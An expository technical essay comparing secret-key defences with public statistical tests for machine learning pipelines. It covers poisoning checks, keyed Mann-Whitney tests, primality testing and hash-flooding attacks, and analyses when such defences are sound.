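# Secret keys as defences in machine learning pipelines, compared with unkeyed statistical defences

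## What a secret key adds to a check on data or models

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data, much of which comes from people its builders don't know. Builders therefore add checks, such as a filter that discards odd training records or a detector that flags suspicious inputs to a trained model. Most of these checks follow a fixed rule, and an attacker who learns the rule can work out in advance what will get past it.

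A designer can publish the rule for a check but make its outcome depend on a secret key, a random value that the defender knows and the attacker does not. A keyed defence is a check or learning procedure whose protection relies on such a key. An unkeyed statistical defence is a test, filter, robust estimator or training method meant to work even if the attacker knows every detail except randomness that the defender draws later.

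Data checks differ from ciphers, which cryptographers have long built around a secret key and a public method. A key can hide which part of the data a check will examine, but it can't make a poor examination good.

### Where attackers get in

In a simple pipeline, the builder collects data, trains a model on it, serves the model to users and releases the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by whether they happen during training or after deployment. Of the two families of attack that matter most here, one happens during training and the other after deployment.

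Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. The attacker may add records or alter existing ones, with or without control over their labels, and NIST lists the internet data used to train large models among the targets. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which simply flipping 40% of the labels at random seriously harmed a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier. Some systems also retrain on the inputs they receive in service, so attackers can still poison them after launch. An attacker who can reach the model itself may change its parameters directly, for instance in federated learning, where many clients send model updates to a central server.

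Evasion happens later, when the model is in use. The attacker doesn't change the trained model, but crafts an input that the model, or a detector in front of it, misjudges. If a slight change to an input makes a classifier give the wrong label, the altered input is called an adversarial example. The usual example is an altered stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit sign. Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, then shows the deployed model the same pattern to trigger the error.

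At the release step, the defender often wants instead to recognise its own output or data later. The attacker wants to remove or forge the hidden mark that identifies them.

Few of the existing defences come with proofs. NIST observes that many mitigations are used because they appear to work in practice, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them. Keys are appealing in large part because cryptography does have proofs, though these cover less than one might hope.

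### What a public test gives away

Many checks on data are hypothesis tests. The tester starts from a null hypothesis, here that a batch of data is ordinary, and computes a single number from the batch, called the test statistic. The null distribution is the distribution of that statistic when the batch is ordinary. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. A p-value near zero is strong evidence against the null hypothesis. When the null hypothesis is true and the statistic is continuous, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tester who rejects every batch with a p-value below 0.05 will reject about 5% of ordinary batches.

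A tester wants to check whether a batch of 100 sensor readings comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A natural statistic is ten times the average reading, which follows the same bell curve under the null hypothesis. At the 5% level, the tester rejects the batch when the average is more than 0.196 from zero. If an attacker submits 99 readings of exactly 0 and one reading of 19, the average is 0.19 and the p-value is about 0.057, so the batch passes, even though a reading 19 standard deviations from the mean would essentially never occur by chance.

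A cap on the largest reading would have caught this attack, but an attacker who knows the cap will place the bad readings just under it. With any fixed public test, the attacker can take as long as needed to search offline for the passing batch that does the most damage.

The p-value does not protect against a batch designed to pass the test. It is the probability that an honest batch would look at least this strange, and the tester cannot use it to work out how often a designed batch will pass.

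Public defences can still work. Suppose a learner needs a typical value from 100 records and takes the median instead of the average. An attacker who controls 40 of the records can set them to anything, and the median will still lie within the range of the 60 honest values. Knowing the rule therefore helps the attacker little. A check can safely be public if everything it lets through is harmless, so a secret key is useful where nobody knows how to make a check that strict.

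### Publish the procedure, keep the key

Cryptographers learned early to distrust defences that rely on hiding the method, such as keeping a test unpublished. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, traces the objection to August Kerckhoffs, who set out six principles for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle, which Claude Shannon shortened to "the enemy knows the system", holds that security must rest on the choice of key alone, and that the designer should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public.

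Kerckhoffs's second principle is partly about honesty in design, but its practical side matters more for machine learning. His third principle was that the key must be easy to change. Petitcolas reads the two together as general advice that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. A stolen 256-bit key can be replaced in a moment, but if the secret was the design of a fraud detector, someone has to invent a new detector.

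The second half of that advice is hard to follow in machine learning when a key has shaped a model's training, because replacing the key means retraining the model.

### Two tools from cryptography

Keyed checks borrow two tools, and each has a definition in the form of a game between an attacker and a referee.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a keyed function whose outputs no efficient observer without the key can tell from random values. In the game, the referee secretly tosses a coin. On heads the referee draws a random key K and puts the keyed function F_K in a closed box. On tails the box holds a truly random function, which is a giant table that assigns every possible input its own independent random output. The attacker sends inputs of its choice to the box, sees the outputs, and then guesses which kind of box it is. Stanford's *Pseudo-Random Functions*, a set of lecture notes, attaches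 three numbers to the definition. A function is a (t, ε, q)-PRF if, for every attacker that runs for at most time t and asks at most q questions,

| Pr[attacker guesses "keyed" when the box holds F_K] − Pr[attacker guesses "keyed" when the box holds a random function] | < ε.

It follows that seeing the function's values on many inputs barely helps an attacker predict its value on a new one, provided the outputs are long enough that a blind guess would fail. An attacker who could make such predictions could use them to tell the boxes apart. According to Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* (2017), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali formalised the idea in 1984. Bogdanov and Rosen also quote an earlier boast by Alan Turing that anticipated it. Turing had a small program on a Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough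 from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed tag that shows that a message came from a key holder and that nobody has altered it since. The sender computes the tag from the key and the message, and the receiver, who has the same key, recomputes it and compares the two. In the game that defines MAC security, a referee draws a key, and the attacker may request correct tags for up to q messages of its choice. The attacker wins by producing a valid tag for any other message, even a meaningless one. The MAC is secure if every attacker that runs within a set time limit wins with probability below some small ε.

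A PRF makes a good MAC, with the function's output on the message serving as the tag. If the function were truly random with T-bit outputs, a forger could only guess the tag of a new message, with a 1 in 2^T chance of success. Using a PRF instead can raise that chance by at most ε, since a larger increase would distinguish the PRF from a random function. But a good MAC need not be a PRF. Stanford gives the example of appending a 1 to every tag, which leaves forging just as hard but lets anyone tell the outputs from random ones.

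HMAC is the most widely used MAC built on hash functions. It hashes the message together with a masked copy of the key, then hashes the result together with a differently masked copy. The draft NIST specification, *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024), limits the number of failed verifications per key, which suggests that answers from a keyed check can help an attacker.

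A message authentication code (MAC) can verify where data came from, but not whether the data are any good. Suppose a hospital's scanner tags every image as it is taken, and the training job verifies the tags a month later. Images that were swapped or edited in storage will almost certainly fail the check. But if someone got the scanner to record a misleading image, that image has a valid tag and will pass. Keyed statistical checks are used to assess the quality of the data themselves.

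### When the secret has to be secret

People use "secret" and "random" loosely about defences, and four arrangements in particular get mixed up.

An email provider that refuses to reveal how its spam filter works is relying on a hidden algorithm, which Kerckhoffs warned against. The secret is spread over source code, documents and the memories of former staff, and nobody can say how many guesses an attacker would need.

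The same provider could publish the filter's entire design except for a 256-bit key that selects which half of the available word features the filter trains on. This is a persistent key, one that stays the same over many checks, often because a model was trained with it. The attacker knows exactly what is missing, which is an improvement, but the key must stay secret as long as the model is in service, while the attacker watches which mail the filter accepts and rejects.

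A fresh key is one that the defender draws after the attacker has committed to the data, and uses for only one check. For example, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, considers a client who has stored a large file with a company and wants to confirm, without downloading the file, that the company still has it. For each challenge, the client draws a new key, and a pseudorandom permutation under that key picks the blocks of the file that the company must account for. The client then sends the key to the company, which needs it to find the blocks. Revealing the key at this point doesn't weaken the check, because the company has already either kept those blocks or deleted them.

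So a fresh key needs secrecy only until the data are submitted. After that the defender can print it in a newspaper. Two conditions come with this: the attacker must have no way to change the data after learning the key, and the next batch must get a new key. (The storage scheme has a persistent key as well. The client uses it to make tags for the blocks before uploading them, and that one stays secret throughout the main version of the scheme.)

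With public randomness, nobody holds a secret. For example, a tax office might roll dice on camera after the filing deadline to decide which returns to audit. Taxpayers can't predict the result, and they can see that the office didn't steer the audit away from its friends, which they couldn't check if the office had drawn a key in private. A defence that needs only this kind of randomness counts as unkeyed, because it works against an attacker who knows everything except the results of rolls that haven't happened yet. A fresh key that the defender reveals after the check is very close to public randomness.

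Randomness is not enough if it is fixed in advance and publicly visible. If a script shuffles records with a seed stored in a public code repository, an attacker can run the same script beforehand and learn the order, even though the shuffle meets every statistical standard.

### A random audit

Suppose a training set has 10,000 records, 100 of them bad. A human reviewer recognises a bad record on sight but has time to inspect only 300. If the reviewer finds even one bad record, the builder rejects the whole set.

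First let a PRF choose. Once the data are in, the builder draws a key K, computes F_K(1), F_K(2) and so on up to F_K(10,000), and sends the reviewer the 300 records with the smallest values. If the values were truly random, every set of 300 would be equally likely. The first record the reviewer opens is good with probability 9,900/10,000. Given that, the next is good with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on, so the chance that all 300 are good is

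(9,900/10,000) × (9,899/9,999) × … × (9,601/9,701) ≈ 0.047.

The check misses all the bad records about 5% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues derive the same formula for corrupted blocks in a stored file. They also give simple bounds, which in this case put the chance of missing all the bad records between 4.5% and 4.9%.

Where the attacker puts the 100 bad records makes no difference, because every arrangement has the same chance of escaping the check. A PRF is not truly random, but this changes the chance only slightly. If an attacker found an arrangement that escaped noticeably more often than 4.7% of the time under the PRF, anyone could use it to win the PRF game by querying the box on the numbers 1 to 10,000 and guessing "keyed" when none of the attacker's 100 positions has one of the 300 lowest values.

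If the reviewer always checks the first 300 of the 10,000 records, or picks 300 using a public seed, the attacker can predict which records will be checked. The attacker then puts the bad records among the other 9,700, and the reviewer misses them every time, despite doing the same work with the same skill as when the choice is secret.

The chance that a random sample catches a bad record depends mostly on the fraction of records that are bad, not on the size of the set. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that 460 random blocks are enough to catch a 1% corruption with probability above 99%, whether the file has ten thousand blocks or a million. Two reviews of the same data, each with its own fresh key, would both miss with probability of about 0.2%, whereas repeating the review with the old key would only recheck the same 300 records.

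Random review is weak against small corruptions. If only one record is bad, a review of 300 misses it 97% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues face the same problem with stored files, and they address it by making small corruptions harmless. The client stores the file with an error-correcting code, extra blocks from which it can rebuild a few lost ones, so an attacker must corrupt many blocks to do lasting damage and will then probably get caught. They write the attacker's chance of success as the probability of damage times the probability of escaping detection. A similar combination looks sensible for training data, with a robust learning method to tolerate a handful of bad records and a random audit to make a large number of them risky for the attacker. However, learning methods often lack the exact guarantees that error-correcting codes give about how much loss they can repair.

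### What a sound keyed check must satisfy

The audit works because of a property that one can state for keyed checks in general. Fix the set of inputs that the defender considers bad, and a small number δ. The check is sound with error δ if

for every bad input x, the fraction of keys under which the check accepts x is at most δ.

In the audit, an input is a whole training set, a bad input is one with 100 or more bad records, and δ is 0.047. A check that rejects everything is sound, so the defender also needs honest data to pass under most keys. Cryptographers use a condition of the same form for hash functions. In Stanford's version, for every pair of different messages, only a small fraction of keys may give both the same hash value.

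The definition allows some bad inputs to get through under each key. In the audit, a great many do, since any arrangement that avoids the chosen 300 will pass, but the attacker does not know which key applies. A stronger definition would require a key under which the check rejects every bad input, but a defender who found such a key could publish it and would not need secrecy. Keyed checks are for cases where no single version of the check is good enough by itself and the weak spots differ from one version to the next.

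The definition also assumes that the attacker chooses x without information about the key. A fresh key guarantees this. With a persistent key, the assumption holds at first but becomes less accurate as the attacker collects answers.

Experiments usually support a weaker claim, that one particular attack fails under most keys. For example, Cheng and colleagues evaluated their keyed Mann–Whitney test, which adds a secret transformation to a standard comparison of two samples, in simulations that cover a single family of poisoned samples. Such evidence is useful, but it is compatible with a total failure of soundness.

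Suppose honest data consists of 10,000 labelled numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the key is a threshold drawn uniformly at random between −2 and 2. The defender computes the share of numbers below the threshold and rejects the batch if that share differs from the expected share by more than two percentage points. If an attacker submits a batch with half its numbers at −1 and half at 1, it passes only when the threshold is within about 0.05 of zero, which happens for roughly 2.5% of keys. An experimenter who tried this attack a thousand times, with a new key each time, would accurately report a detection rate above 97%.

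Another attacker flips the labels in an honest batch and leaves the numbers unchanged. Whatever the key is, this batch passes exactly as often as an honest one, which is nearly always, because the share of numbers below a threshold does not depend on the labels.

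## Keyed hypothesis tests for poisoned training data

Programs that set up an encrypted connection often have to check whether a number supplied by someone else is prime. This is much like checking training data for poison, because a stranger supplies the input, the receiver runs a public test on it, and a bad input that passes does harm. Primality testing is also a rare case where mathematicians have proved soundness, meaning that every bad input fails under all but a small fraction of keys.

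### Primality testing with random bases

The Miller–Rabin test takes an odd number n and a base a between 1 and n − 1. The tester writes n − 1 as 2^e × d, with d odd, and computes the remainders when a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on up to a^(2^(e−1)d) are divided by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither happens, n is composite.

Some composites meet the condition for some bases. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89, but 2^11 = 2048 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047, and so does 2^1023, because 1023 is a multiple of 11. Base 2 therefore fails to show that 2047 is composite, though base 3 does show it. Of the 2,046 bases, 242 fail to show that 2047 is composite.

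Louis Monier and Michael Rabin proved that, for any odd composite, at most a quarter of the possible bases in the Miller–Rabin primality test fail to reveal that it is composite. If the receiver draws t bases at random after the number has arrived, the bases serve as a fresh key, and a composite passes with probability at most 4^−t, however it was chosen. With forty bases, this bound is 2^−80.

The proof requires random bases, but many programs ignored this. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) examined how widely used software libraries test for primes and constructed composites that pass the tests. The JavaScript Big Number library picks its bases at random from the 168 primes below 1000, so an attacker can't tell which ones it will use, but Albrecht and colleagues built a 4,279-bit composite that passes the test for all 168. An attacker doesn't need to know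 the key if the effective key space, the number of keys that make the check behave differently, is small enough for one input to satisfy every key.

The GNU GMP library generates bases that look random, but it starts its random number generator from the same state each time, so the bases depend only on the number under test. Albrecht and colleagues searched for 33,885 core-hours and found a 1,024-bit composite that always passes 15 rounds, the minimum the library's documentation recommends.

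OpenSSL's primality test chose its bases unpredictably, but it used only two of them for numbers of 1,300 bits or more. Its documentation gave an error rate below 2^−80, which is correct for numbers drawn at random, because very few bases fail to reveal that a typical large composite is composite. An attacker can instead choose n = (2x + 1)(4x + 1), with x odd and both factors prime. Almost exactly a quarter of all bases then fail, so n passes the test with probability about 1/16. Treating the documented error rate as protection against an attacker is the same mistake as treating a p-value that way. If a program silently rejects bad numbers and waits for another, the attacker can keep trying and will need 16 attempts on average.

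The test that Albrecht and colleagues recommend, Baillie–PSW, has no key. It combines one Miller–Rabin round, always with base 2, with a test based on Lucas sequences. At the time, nobody knew of a composite that passes both or had proved that none exists, and the number theorist Carl Pomerance had argued heuristically that there are infinitely many. Developers can therefore choose between a test whose proof depends on unpredictable bases and a public test that nobody has managed to break in decades. Baillie–PSW takes about as much computation as three Miller–Rabin rounds, which helps explain the recommendation. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, later addressed caller error with a test that takes only the number to be tested, so the caller cannot choose the wrong number of rounds, and that comes with a guarantee for all inputs.

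### A secret polynomial in front of a rank test

Cheng and colleagues cite the primality work as related to their own proposal, which adds a key to a test for poisoned training data. The defender starts with a trusted sample of records and assumes that it comes from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. A detection module compares each new batch with the trusted sample and discards the batch if the two differ too much. The module runs before training, so the learning algorithm needs no changes.

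For the comparison they use the Mann–Whitney test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The tester pools the two samples, sorts them, and gives each value its rank, with tied values sharing the average of their ranks. If the batch has m values with ranks that add up to W, the statistic is

U = W − m(m + 1)/2.

The Mann–Whitney U statistic is the number of pairs, one value from the batch and one from the trusted sample, in which the batch's value is larger, with ties counting as half. If the batch has m values, the trusted sample has n, and both come from the same distribution, U is roughly normal with mean mn/2 and standard deviation √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). For 50 values in each sample, the mean is 1,250 and the standard deviation is about 145, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when U differs from 1,250 by more than about 284.

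U only measures whether the batch's values tend to be larger or smaller than the trusted ones, so the test can miss other differences. Cheng and colleagues compared a million values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 with another million that were all either −15 or 15. The p-value was 0.99 because the values at 15 were larger than the normal values and those at −15 were smaller, so their effects on U cancelled out.

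The remedy is to apply a secret random polynomial R to every value in both samples before ranking them, with new coefficients each time the module runs. If R(x) = x², then −15 and 15 both become 225, so the whole batch ranks above almost every honest value and the test rejects it. But an attacker can also evade the squared test. Half of a standard normal sample lies further than 0.674 from zero, so a batch with all its values at −0.674 and 0.674 passes as easily as −15 and 15 passed the original test. Since no single polynomial is enough, the defender draws several and keeps them secret.

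Cheng and colleagues combine the resulting p-values p₁, …, p_ℓ by Stouffer's method, which converts each to a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve with that much probability to its left, and adds them up:

Z = (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + … + Φ⁻¹(p_ℓ)) / √ℓ,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The combined p-value is Φ(Z). Nine p-values of 0.2 would each be unremarkable, but together they give Z ≈ −2.5 and a combined p-value of about 0.006. (Their paper prints ℓ in place of √ℓ, apparently a slip, because it also gives the variance of the sum as ℓ. Dividing by ℓ would be right only if all the z-scores were identical.)

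### The experiment and the cubic problem

The experiment tests the defence of a standard normal distribution against batches of values at −q and q, for q = 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. Each run compares 50 attack values with 50 honest ones under nine random polynomials of degree up to 4, with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. There were 1,000 runs for each q, and the same number comparing two honest samples. Cheng and colleagues report that the combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned batches, and that honest batches did not seem much affected.

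The thousand runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all used the same nine polynomials and so tested many batches against only one set of keys. The criterion for a successful attack also favours the defender, since it requires the attacker's average p-value to be at least as high as an honest user's, which is about 0.5. An attacker with p-values around 0.3 would count as having failed, even though nearly every batch would pass a test with a 5% threshold.

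Cheng and colleagues note that their test can fail when q is far from the centre. A polynomial of odd degree then maps −q and q to opposite extremes, and the batch passes just as it did without a key. A polynomial of even degree maps both to the same side, and the test always rejects them. They conclude that designers must choose the polynomials carefully.

The method of combining p-values makes this failure much worse than the paper suggests. Of the 234 polynomials that its rules allow, 54 are cubic. If the attacker submits 25 values at −10 and 25 at 10, any of those cubics ranks half the batch below every honest value and half above, so U is exactly 1,250 and the p-value is 1. A p-value of 1 has a z-score of plus infinity, so the combined p-value is also 1, whatever finite z-scores the other eight polynomials produce. About 91% of random draws of nine polynomials include at least one cubic.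 Capping p-values just below 1 avoids the infinity, but one very high p-value can still offset a very low one. A defender who wants any single alarm to count should use the smallest p-value instead of the sum of z-scores.

### How many keys there really are

Five coefficients with three possible values each give 243 polynomials, and removing the nine of degree below 2 leaves 234. The Mann–Whitney test uses only ranks, so adding a constant to a polynomial doesn't change the result, which reduces the count to 78. Flipping a polynomial's sign reverses the order of its values. This changes U to mn − U but leaves the two-sided p-value unchanged, which reduces the count to 39.

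Even some of the 39 give the same test. The polynomials x³, x³ + x, x³ + x² + x and x³ − x² + x all increase along the whole line, so they preserve the original order and give the ordinary unkeyed test. About one in ten of the 234 polynomials leaves the test unchanged for this reason. Likewise, x², x⁴ and x⁴ + x² all rank values by their distance from zero. These overlaps leave at most 34 different tests.

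A defender can run all 34 tests on every batch. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, each test would have to reject at a p-value below 0.05/34, or about 0.0015, and there would then be no choice of test to keep secret. Choosing a test at random also seems to hinder the attacker less than the word "random" implies. The attacker needs a batch of 50 values that keeps 34 statistics within bounds, and because each bound leaves some slack, a computer search has a lot of freedom to find one. Cheng and colleagues didn't try such an attacker, but they suggest other families of tests, such as those based on B-splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. A key becomes more useful when the family is too large for the defender to run in full, provided that its tests rank the data differently.

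### Nine p-values from one batch

Stouffer's method assumes that the p-values are independent. These nine all come from the same hundred numbers, and the polynomials overlap heavily, so a batch that looks odd under one polynomial will probably look odd under several. If ρ is the average correlation between pairs of the nine z-scores, Z has variance 1 + 8ρ under the null hypothesis instead of 1. If the z-scores are jointly normal, an average correlation of 0.3 would raise the false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 19%, and nine identical tests would raise it to 29%.

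Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and mention other formulas for dependent p-values, but these need the joint distribution of the p-values, which is hard to get. An easier option, described in *Application of the Cramér-Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions* (2021), is to run k tests on the same data, each at level α/k, and reject if any one of them does. The false-alarm rate then can't exceed α, whatever the dependence. Another easier option is a permutation test, in which the defender keeps the nine polynomials fixed, repeatedly reshuffles which 50 of the hundred values count as trusted, and recomputes Z each time. The recomputed values show how large Z gets by chance, with the dependence already included.

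### A public test on the same attack

The attack may not have required a keyed defence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, another standard way to compare two samples, has no key and a much smaller blind spot. For every number x, the tester computes the share of each sample at or below x, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. Two different distributions always have different shares at or below some x, so the test will detect the difference with enough data.

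Cheng and colleagues do not make this comparison, but the figures follow from the normal distribution. For a batch split evenly between −q and q, the share of values at or below a given point is 0 below −q, one half between the two points, and 1 from q upwards. The largest gap from the standard normal is therefore the larger of Φ(−q) and 1/2 − Φ(−q), which is about 0.50 for q = 3, 0.48 for q = 2, 0.34 for q = 1 and 0.31 for q = 0.5. With 50 values in each sample, the 5% threshold is near 1.36 × √(2/50), or 0.27, so all four attacks exceed it. Because samples fluctuate, the test would miss some batches at q = 0.5, but a rough binomial calculation puts the detection rate there at about 97%, and the other three attacks would be detected more often. On this evidence, the secret polynomials fixed a weakness that the defender could have avoided by choosing a different public test.

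An attacker who knows about the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will stop using two spikes. The attacker might instead move values outwards, so that 45% of the batch lies below −0.674, 45% above 0.674 and 10% in between, where half of an honest sample would be. The share of values below any point then differs from the honest share by at most 0.20, and the batch will usually pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But if the values follow the normal shape within each region, a batch value is further from zero than an honest value in 70% of pairs, and the Mann–Whitney test on the squared values gives a U about 3.4 standard deviations from its mean, with a p-value near 0.0006. The Mann–Whitney test detects the change because squaring combines the excess from both tails, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic records only the largest gap.

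A key still helps, because the attacker has to satisfy every test it might select, not just the one the defender announced. For a single column of numbers, I think the benefit is modest, since the public test leaves the attacker less room as batches grow. With 5,000 values on each side of the comparison, its threshold is about 0.027.

Both tests can miss small amounts of poison. If an attacker replaces five of 50 honest values with any values at all, the expected U changes by at most 125, which is less than one standard deviation, whichever polynomial is used. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap changes by at most 0.10. Both tests limit the influence of any one record, which makes them dependable with messy data but also lets a few extreme values through, so the learning method itself has to tolerate those.

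Neither test can detect poison that follows the reference distribution, such as the batch of flipped labels described earlier. If two random quantities X and Y have the same distribution, then so do R(X) and R(Y) for every function R, so no choice of key can separate them. A test on one feature at a time also misses changes in how features are related. For example, it would miss tall people being recorded as light and short people as heavy if the overall distributions of height and weight stayed the same. Cheng and colleagues themselves list attacks in which the opponent adds only legitimate records, chosen to bias the model.

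### Secret directions in many dimensions

The case for a key is stronger for real records, which have many features. Statisticians have developed powerful two-sample tests for such data, many of which use examples to learn which differences to measure. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked six of them with full knowledge of each test, including its learned parameters. They took two samples that really differed and changed every item in one sample very slightly, in whatever direction most reduced the test statistics.

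Before the attack, five of the six tests detected the difference every time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After it, their detection rates were between 8% and 28%. Raising an alarm when any of the six tests detected a difference worked better, though still only 43% of the time. The tests already set their thresholds by random reshuffling or resampling, but this randomness doesn't protect them because it doesn't hide what the statistic measures. Xu and colleagues also found that alterations designed for one type of test worked against others, so a defender who kept secret only which of the six they used would probably gain little.

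Their own fix, training the test on attacked samples, uses no key. It raised detection under attack to 91% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But the trained test detected only 23% of attacked samples on particle physics data and almost none on a synthetic mixture, and on both it also became much worse at detecting ordinary differences.

The defender can instead test the data along a secret direction. Each record is a list of d numbers, which the defender reduces to a single weighted sum using secret random weights before running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the results. An attacker who knows the weights can make the batch match along that direction and change it freely in the others. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) restates a 2007 theorem that limits an attacker who doesn't know them. If two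 distributions in two or more dimensions differ, and the moments of vector length under one of them don't grow too fast, then the directions along which the two look identical have measure zero, so a random direction separates them with probability 1.

Only one of the two distributions has to satisfy the growth condition, so the defender can check it for the trusted data, and the attacker can't evade the test by submitting data that violates it. This is similar to the Miller–Rabin primality test, where every composite number has many keys (the randomly chosen bases) that reveal it as composite.

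But the theorem applies to whole distributions, not samples, and it doesn't give the size of the difference along a typical direction. If the data has 1,000 uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, and the attacker shifts the entire batch by five standard deviations in a single direction, the shift along a random direction is roughly 1/√1000 of that, or 0.16 standard deviations. The corresponding gap is about 0.06, and the defender would need about 930 records on each side to bring the 5% threshold down to that level.

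Drawing more directions helps, though Fraiman and colleagues say the number needed is an open question in many applications. *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* (2015) notes that using too few directions reduces power. It also notes that the standard table of thresholds no longer applies to a test based on the largest statistic over several directions, so the tester must obtain thresholds another way, normally by simulation.

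A fixed public list of directions is enough for some comparisons when there is no attacker. Fraiman and colleagues cite a theorem that (d² + d)/2 suitable directions, or 55 in ten dimensions, can distinguish any two elliptical distributions, which are the normal distribution and others with ellipse-shaped contours. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022) turns this into a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But an attacker need not submit elliptical data, and outside such families no finite list of directions is enough to determine a distribution. A public list therefore has the same weakness as a fixed list of prime bases in a primality test, and the defender avoids it in the same way, by drawing the directions after the batch has arrived.

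### Retries and watchful attackers

Cheng and colleagues warn that their scheme assumes nobody uses the model until learning is complete. An attacker who can alternate between submitting data and querying the model can tell from a change in its behaviour that a poisoned batch got in. Because the module draws new polynomials for every batch, the attacker learns about a key that is no longer in use, but also learns when to stop trying. A batch that passes with 5% of keys has a 64% chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts, so the defender has to limit attempts or penalise rejected submissions.

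Fresh choices can withstand a more intrusive attacker than this. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) deals with tests that read a few entries of a huge table to judge whether it obeys an algebraic rule, while an attacker alters up to t entries for every one that the tester reads. With q reads per round and r rounds, the attacker makes at most qrt alterations. The chance that a given round meets one of them is at most

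αqrt + β,

where α measures how likely the tester is to read any particular entry and β allows for the chance that the reads become more predictable than intended. The bound depends on the likeliest choice, not on the number of possible choices. By that standard the polynomial scheme is somewhat weaker than 34 equally likely tests, because about a tenth of its draws land on the raw test.

The trusted sample is another kind of secret, and unlike the polynomials it stays the same from batch to batch. But a defender who can collect more data can get the benefit of hiding honest data from an attacker without keeping anything secret beforehand. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that a defender can make an attacker who sees the sample before corrupting part of it no more powerful than one who must choose the corruption before the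 sample exists. The defender collects a larger sample and runs the same algorithm on a random part of it, drawn after the corruption. This works for every statistical task and every type of corruption in their framework.

To match an algorithm that uses n records to within ε, Blanc and Valiant's proof requires a sample of order n⁴/ε⁴, times a logarithmic factor. With n = 50 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 60 billion records. They also show that some increase is unavoidable. In one counting problem, an attacker who sees the data forces the defender to collect roughly the square of the number of records that would otherwise be enough. Hiding data can therefore reduce the number of records needed, but it doesn't make an otherwise impossible task possible, at least when each record has finitely many possible values. Subsampling removes only the advantage the attacker gains from seeing the data,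 and the random subsample contains about the same share of poison as the full dataset.

### Keyed tests of randomness

Cheng and colleagues propose extending their idea to the tests that cryptographers use on random number generators. An attacker who controls a generator and knows the tests can produce numbers that pass them all but are not random at all. Their example is the minimum distance test, which places 8,000 points from the generator in a square with sides of 10,000 and finds the smallest distance between any two. For a good generator, the square of that distance follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.995. To add a key, they would apply a secret permutation of the square to the points before measuring.

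A keyed version is needed because an attacker can pass the public version with a fixed list of 8,000 points that happens to have an acceptable smallest distance between points. But if the key is a uniformly random permutation of the cells in a very fine grid over the square, the test would measure the randomness of the defender's key instead of the randomness of the submitted points. Such a permutation sends any 8,000 distinct cells to a random set of 8,000 cells. Points in a straight line, listed in order, would therefore pass about as often as the output of a perfect generator, and so would the same list submitted every day for a year.

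A transformation that completely scrambles the data hides the check from the attacker, but it also removes the pattern the check was meant to detect. A more restrained key, such as a secret rotation or stretching of the square, would keep straight lines straight, leaving a pattern the test could detect. Similarly, random bases work in primality testing because a composite number stays composite whichever base the tester picks.

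## Keyed hashing in data structures, caches and records

A key that completely scrambles its input ruins a test for patterns, but it suits a program that only has to find items again. Such a program must send each item to the same place every time, though any place will do. Machine learning pipelines contain many such programs, which look up words, skip documents they have already processed, count events and reuse earlier computations. Most of them use hashing, which turns an item of any length into a short number by a fixed rule.

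### How colliding entries slow a hash table

A hash table keeps its items in ℓ numbered buckets. To store a string, the program computes the string's hash, divides it by ℓ, and uses the remainder as the bucket number. When several strings land in the same bucket (a collision), the program keeps them in a list and searches that list at every lookup. If there are about as many buckets as strings, most lists are very short, and storing n strings takes time roughly proportional to n.

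If all n strings land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new string with all the earlier ones, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about four billion for 90,000 strings.

Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed how easily an attacker can bring this about. Perl used a hash function with only 32 bits of internal state. Crosby and Wallach searched for short strings that took the state from zero back to zero, because any sequence of such strings also hashes to zero. In half an hour on a 450 MHz processor, they found 46 such strings, each eight letters long. Joining them three at a time gave 46³, or about 97,000, longer strings with the same hash. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to store 90,000 of these, but less than two seconds to store a similar list built to attack a different version of Perl.

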